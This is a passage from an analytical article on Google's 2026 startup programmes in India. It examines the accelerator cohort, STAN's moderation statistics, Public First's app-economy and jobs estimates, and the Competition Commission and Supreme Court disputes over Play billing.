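The DeepMind accelerator is the only one of these that also takes research teams and non-profits.

The Market Access Program deals with a problem Lobana described in January, that many startups have a good product but get stuck between a successful trial and regular sales. Suppose a startup makes an agent that checks a bank's paperwork against new regulations, and ten of the bank's employees try it for three months and like it. Before the bank buys it for 5,000 employees, it will want a security review, a support contract and some assurance that the startup will still exist in two years. An introduction from Google can get the founders a meeting with the person who decides whether to buy.

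The training for app developers is more basic. Google will work with the governments of Rajasthan, Odisha and Madhya Pradesh to offer its Play Academy course, which covers building, launching and expanding apps and games. Google's *Opening India's developer ecosystem to new avenues for growth* (2025) announced more than 30 hours of training for game developers, but for only 500 people. It also reported 270,000 registrations and 30,000 course completions in three months for a separate programme on generative AI. At that rate, 10,000 registrations would lead to about 1,100 completions. Google has not said whether its new target counts people who enrol or people who finish.

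### What founders pay and what Google gains

Google's accelerators have traditionally charged no fee and taken no shares, so founders mainly give up time. But Antler makes its money by buying shares in young companies, and Google also invests in some startups through its AI Futures Fund.

Google mostly gains future customers from supporting startups. A startup that designs its product with Google's engineers will probably build it on Gemini and Google Cloud, and its bill from Google grows with its sales. If the startup then sells its agent to a bank, Google also earns from the bank's use of it.

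Many cloud companies, including Google, give startups free computing credits, which can hide whether a product makes money. Suppose a startup charges 10 rupees for each customer call its agent answers, and each call uses 6 rupees of computing. While the credits last, the startup appears to keep all 10 rupees. Once they run out, it keeps 4 rupees, before salaries. Founders can avoid being misled by calculating their costs at full price from the start.

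Google's offer still looks good for most startups, since Amazon and Microsoft run similar schemes and founders can compare them. Moving to another supplier later takes work, because a prompt that works well with Gemini may work badly with another model. A startup that keeps a few hundred real tasks with known good answers can test a rival model in a day or two, which also helps it negotiate prices.

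### Twenty companies from 2,500 applications

Google chose the 20 companies in its main accelerator from about 2,500 applications, according to *Announcing the 2026 cohort of Google for Startups Accelerator* (CV, 2026). In the July post, Google said they worked in "high-impact sectors like climate, healthcare, and finance", and seven of the 20 work in those three sectors. The largest single group, with six companies, makes tools for other software developers. Nine of the 20 descriptions mention agents. For example, SuperBryn tests voice agents and monitors them in use, and OnFinanceAI builds agents for compliance and audit at financial institutions. Adalat AI automates clerical work in Indian courts.

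The eight companies Google showed at the event were a separate group. One of them, Emergent, lets people describe an app in ordinary language and has agents write the code. For example, if the owner of a coaching centre in Indore asked for an app that records attendance and messages parents when a pupil is absent, the agents would plan the screens and database, write the program, run it, and fix any faults they found, such as an "absent" button that does nothing. The owner could easily see whether the button works, but would find it much harder to tell whether a stranger could download the pupils' phone numbers.

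Superjoin's agent works inside spreadsheets. A finance manager might ask why March's profit is lower than the forecast, and the agent would trace the formulas back through several sheets to the number that changed. VideoSDK supplies ready-made code for live calls and voice agents, so a clinic's developer could add an agent that books appointments without building the audio system.

Google gave no figures for how well these products work. It does publish some results for its startup programmes, but they are hard to interpret. Its accelerators have supported 277 Indian startups over ten years, and Google says 94 per cent of them, or about 260, continue "to build and scale". That is a high survival rate for startups, but Google picks companies that already look strong, and some joined too recently to have had much time to fail. Google also does not say whether the figure includes very small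 companies with no sales.

The companies now in the Market Access Program have raised $200 million from investors. Google does not say how many companies are in the programme, or how much of the money they raised before joining. The programme is meant to help startups sell to large customers, so the number of contracts they have signed would be a better measure of its success.

The accelerator began with a meeting in Bengaluru around the start of July and should have ended about three months later. Google does not appear to have published results for the class by early December. A useful test of the mentoring would be to compare the 20 companies' sales after a year with those of the 20 applicants that came closest to getting in. The groups were presumably similar at the start, so a large difference would suggest that the mentoring helped.

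### STAN's moderation results

Google invested in STAN, the gaming platform that uses Gemini to moderate audio, through its AI Futures Fund in 2025, so it has a stake in both the company and the product it was promoting.

Google said that STAN's coverage, presumably the share of users' audio that it checks, grew fourteenfold with Gemini. If so, STAN previously checked at most about 7 per cent of the audio, and almost any automatic system would have produced a large gain from that starting point.

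The 90 per cent fall in errors could refer to the number of mistakes or to the error rate. For example, if moderators used to make 100 mistakes a month while checking 1,000 hours of audio, and the new system checks 14,000 hours, a 90 per cent fall in the number would leave 10 mistakes a month. The same fall in the rate, from one mistake in 10 hours to one in 100, would leave 140, more than before. Google also does not separate abuse that the system missed from harmless talk that it blocked, though these mistakes would affect users very differently.

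The 23 per cent rise in user retention has the same problem. If 40 of every 100 new users stayed before, a relative rise of 23 per cent would bring that to about 49, while a rise of 23 percentage points would bring it to 63. STAN could have separated the effect of moderation from that of other changes by turning the system on for a random half of its users, but Google mentions no such test.

### What the 5.3 trillion rupees includes

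Google attributes its estimate for the app economy to a "third-party evaluation". The measures match those in a series of national estimates by Public First, a British consultancy that also produced the Indian figures for 2024. Menon (2026), in *EMEA's Mobile Gateway*, says that Google commissioned the European part of the series. According to a notice in Public First's *2024 impact and contributions for India*, the consultancy prepared the document for Google, but Google supplied no additional data and does not endorse the estimates. Google has nevertheless publicised the Indian total two years in a row.

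Public First's *Impact of Play and Android EMEA* (2026) explains the European version of the model. Public First adds up six kinds of revenue: sales in the Play store, services such as taxi rides and deliveries, mobile network charges, digital media, online shopping and smartphone sales. It attributes all the Play sales to Android. For the other five, it multiplies the national total by Android's market share. The Asian estimates have their own method note, so details may differ for India.

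Android runs roughly 95 per cent of India's smartphones, so if Indians spent 1 trillion rupees on mobile calls and data, the model would attribute about 950 billion of it to Android, even if some Android users never opened the Play store.

Adding up revenue also counts some money more than once. Suppose a phone maker sells a phone for 12,000 rupees and spends 200 of that on advertising in a news app. The model counts 12,000 rupees as smartphone revenue and 200 as digital media revenue, so the 200 rupees are counted twice. Gross domestic product (GDP) avoids this by counting only the value that each business adds. According to Free Press Journal's *YouTube Ecosystem Added Over ₹18,000 Crore To India’s GDP*, the consultancy Oxford Economics put YouTube's contribution to GDP in 2025 at more than 180 billion rupees. The Android figure is 29 times as large, but the ratio means very little because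 the Android figure measures revenue and the YouTube figure measures contribution to GDP.

The word "generated" is a bigger problem than the double counting, because it implies that the revenue would not exist without Google, which the model does not test. It would be fairer to say that 5.3 trillion rupees of business involved Android phones. Without Android, another company would probably have supplied a cheap operating system, and people would still have taken taxis and bought groceries. The claim does have some basis, because cheap phones brought many people online who would otherwise have waited years. In the 2024 report, Public First estimated that free Android software had saved phone makers 252 billion rupees, and 89 per cent of Indian users had an Android device as their first smartphone.

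Public First was more careful in its British report, *The UK's Mobile Gateway*, which separates developers' revenue from the wider mobile economy. The report puts the revenue that Play and Android generated for developers in 2025 at £770 million, and says they "helped anchor" a wider mobile economy of £104 billion. Google's figure for India combines the two measures, so a reader cannot tell that the developers' part is tiny.

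### Growth of 28 or 32.5 per cent

Free Press Journal's *Google Unveils New AI Programmes, Tools for India Ecosystem* (2026) reported that the total had risen 28 per cent in a year. But Google had put the 2024 total at 4 trillion rupees, and a rise from 4 to 5.3 trillion is 32.5 per cent.

Rounding could explain the gap. If the 2024 total was 4.14 trillion rupees, which Google would have rounded to 4, growth was 28 per cent. Exchange rates could explain it equally well, because Public First did its 2024 calculations in dollars and converted the results to rupees. The rupee averaged about 84 to the dollar in 2024 and 87 in 2025, so growth of 32.5 per cent in rupees is about 28 per cent in dollars. Neither explanation suggests a serious mistake, but Google should say which currency its growth figure is based on.

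Google's startup post dates the 5.3 trillion rupees to "between 2024 and 2025", but the figure is almost certainly for 2025 alone, as press coverage reported the same day. If it covered both years, the 4 trillion for 2024 would leave only 1.3 trillion for 2025, a fall of two-thirds.

### What Indian publishers earn through Play

Indian publishers earned 6.9 billion rupees ($79 million) from overseas consumers through Play in 2025, Entrepreneur India reported. This is 0.13 per cent of Google's headline estimate. It was also more than twice what they earned at home, so their domestic earnings were below 3.45 billion rupees and their total earnings through the store were below 10.4 billion, less than 0.2 per cent of the estimate.

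App developers also have other income. Many free apps earn their money from advertising, and redBus sells bus tickets, which do not go through Google's payment system. Indians also buy many foreign apps. Business Standard's *AI, entertainment push app revenue to record $345 mn in Q2* (2026) gives the research company Sensor Tower's figure of $345 million for the whole Indian app market from April to June. Four such quarters would come to about $1.4 billion, or 2.3 per cent of $60 billion, and that total probably includes Apple's store.

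Indian developers do better on downloads. Their apps had 10.8 billion downloads from Google Play in 2025, up from 7.2 billion the year before, and overseas downloads nearly doubled to 2.3 billion. A comparison with other countries in the series shows that Indian developers have difficulty turning those users into income. The figures below come from Google's data for India and three 2026 Public First reports, *Indonesia’s Digital Gateway*, *Japan’s Digital Gateway* and *Singapore’s Digital Gateway*.

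| Country | Total attributed to Play and Android | Jobs | Jobs per $1 million | Overseas downloads | Overseas earnings through Play | Earnings per overseas download |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | $60 billion | 3.9 million | 65 | 2.3 billion | $79 million | 3 cents |
| Indonesia | $43 billion | 250,000 | 6 | 690 million | Not stated | – |
| Japan | $31 billion | 950,000 | 31 | 1.3 billion | $940 million | 72 cents |
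| Singapore | $4.5 billion | 86,000 | 19 | 5.4 billion | $2.2 billion | 41 cents |

An overseas download earns a Japanese publisher about 20 times as much as it earns an Indian one. Japanese companies make expensive games for devoted players, while a typical Indian success abroad is Ludo King, a free board game with nearly 100 million foreign downloads. The Play Accelerator could help if it teaches Indian companies how to charge for their apps.

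Over the year, India also fell from second to third in the world for active developers on Play, and the share of its developers with users overseas fell from 79 to 72 per cent. Google did not compare either figure with the previous year's.

An earlier estimate casts doubt on the earnings figure. *India's App Market*, which another consultancy, Access Partnership, prepared for Google, put Indian developers' overseas earnings through Play at 36 billion rupees in 2023. If both estimates were right, those earnings would have fallen by 81 per cent in two years while overseas downloads rose sharply, which is hard to believe. The consultancies probably counted different things, or one of them is badly wrong. Google processes these payments, so it could easily settle the matter.

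### The 3.9 million jobs

Google's figure of 3.9 million (39 lakh) jobs covers app developers, people whose work depends on them, and "spillover" jobs elsewhere in the economy. The 2024 figure was 3.5 million, including 800,000 jobs making phones.

Public First estimates jobs separately from revenue. In the European version, it calculates the share of job advertisements that mention app development, applies that share to the country's whole workforce, and multiplies the result by Android's market share. It then adds other jobs using a 3:1 multiplier from the Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank.

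This method would be risky in India, where most people work on farms, in small family businesses or as casual labourers and did not get their jobs through an advertisement. Suppose one advertisement in 500 mentions app development. Applying that share to about 600 million workers gives 1.2 million app jobs, while applying it only to the roughly 150 million in regular salaried work gives 300,000. The multiplier then enlarges any error in the first step. Public First may have corrected for this in its Indian estimate, but Google published the total without explaining the calculation.

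The comparison with Indonesia adds to the doubt, because India's revenue figure is 1.4 times Indonesia's but its jobs figure is nearly 16 times as large. Low wages cannot explain this, since Indonesian wages are low too. India has a very large industry that writes software for foreign clients, which would raise the number of job advertisements, and the phone factories probably add more. If that is the reason, many of the 3.9 million people make products for companies abroad and have little to do with India's own app economy.

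Google also cited Public First's estimate that AI tools could make Indian developers 33 per cent more efficient. Public First gives the same figure for Indonesia and Japan. In the European method note, it divides a developer's work into tasks such as coding and testing, then assumes how much time AI saves on each. Identical results for such different countries suggest that the Indian figure comes from shared assumptions rather than measurements of Indian developers.

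### Disputes over Play's rules

Developers have fought Google for years over the fees it charges them to sell through the Play store. Google has traditionally kept 15 to 30 per cent of what users spend on digital goods in Play apps, such as subscriptions and extra lives in a game. Access Partnership notes that 97 per cent of developers distribute their apps free, so the fee affects only a small minority, though that minority includes the most successful paid apps.

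The Competition Commission of India fined Google about 9.4 billion rupees in 2022 for abusing its position through its billing rules. An appeal tribunal cut the fine to about 2.2 billion rupees in 2025. By then, Google had begun to let Indian developers offer another payment system alongside its own, with a fee 4 percentage points lower. On a 100-rupee subscription with a 15 per cent fee, the developer would pay Google 11 rupees instead of 15, and might pay the other payment company 2. The developer would then save 2 rupees, which is a weak reason to build and maintain a second system.

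Several developers refused to pay on these terms. Google removed their apps in March 2024, then restored them within days after the government objected. Google argued in *Upholding a fair and equitable experience for India’s thriving digital ecosystem* that these developers could still distribute their apps through other Android stores or their own websites. That is true, and Apple allows much less freedom on iPhones in India. But few Indians look for apps outside Play, so a dating service that leaves the store would lose most of its new customers.

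In a separate case, the Indian gaming company WinZO complained that Google allowed only some kinds of real-money games on Play. The CCI ordered an investigation in November 2024 after forming an initial view that Google may have broken competition law, according to Business Standard's *CCI closes antitrust inquiry against Google over real-money gaming apps* (2026). Google offered commitments to settle the case, and Business Standard's *CCI revises commitment rules as Google, IndiGo proposals await decision* (2026) reported that they were still awaiting a decision in August 2026.

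The CCI closed the case in September without deciding whether Google had acted unfairly. India had banned real-money online games in 2025, and Thyagarajan reports in *CCI closes WinZO antitrust case against Google after online gaming ban* that the CCI saw no lawful market left in which a remedy could work.

On 3 November the Supreme Court heard developers' challenge to Google's billing policies and contracts, and asked the developers about their ability to use other payment providers, according to Business Standard's *SC questions app developers on opting out of Google's Play billing system* (2026). Google can point to the alternative it already offers, but the developers can answer that it saves them almost nothing. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December. Its decision will hardly affect redBus and will matter most to companies that sell subscriptions or digital goods,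 including any that come through the Play Accelerator.
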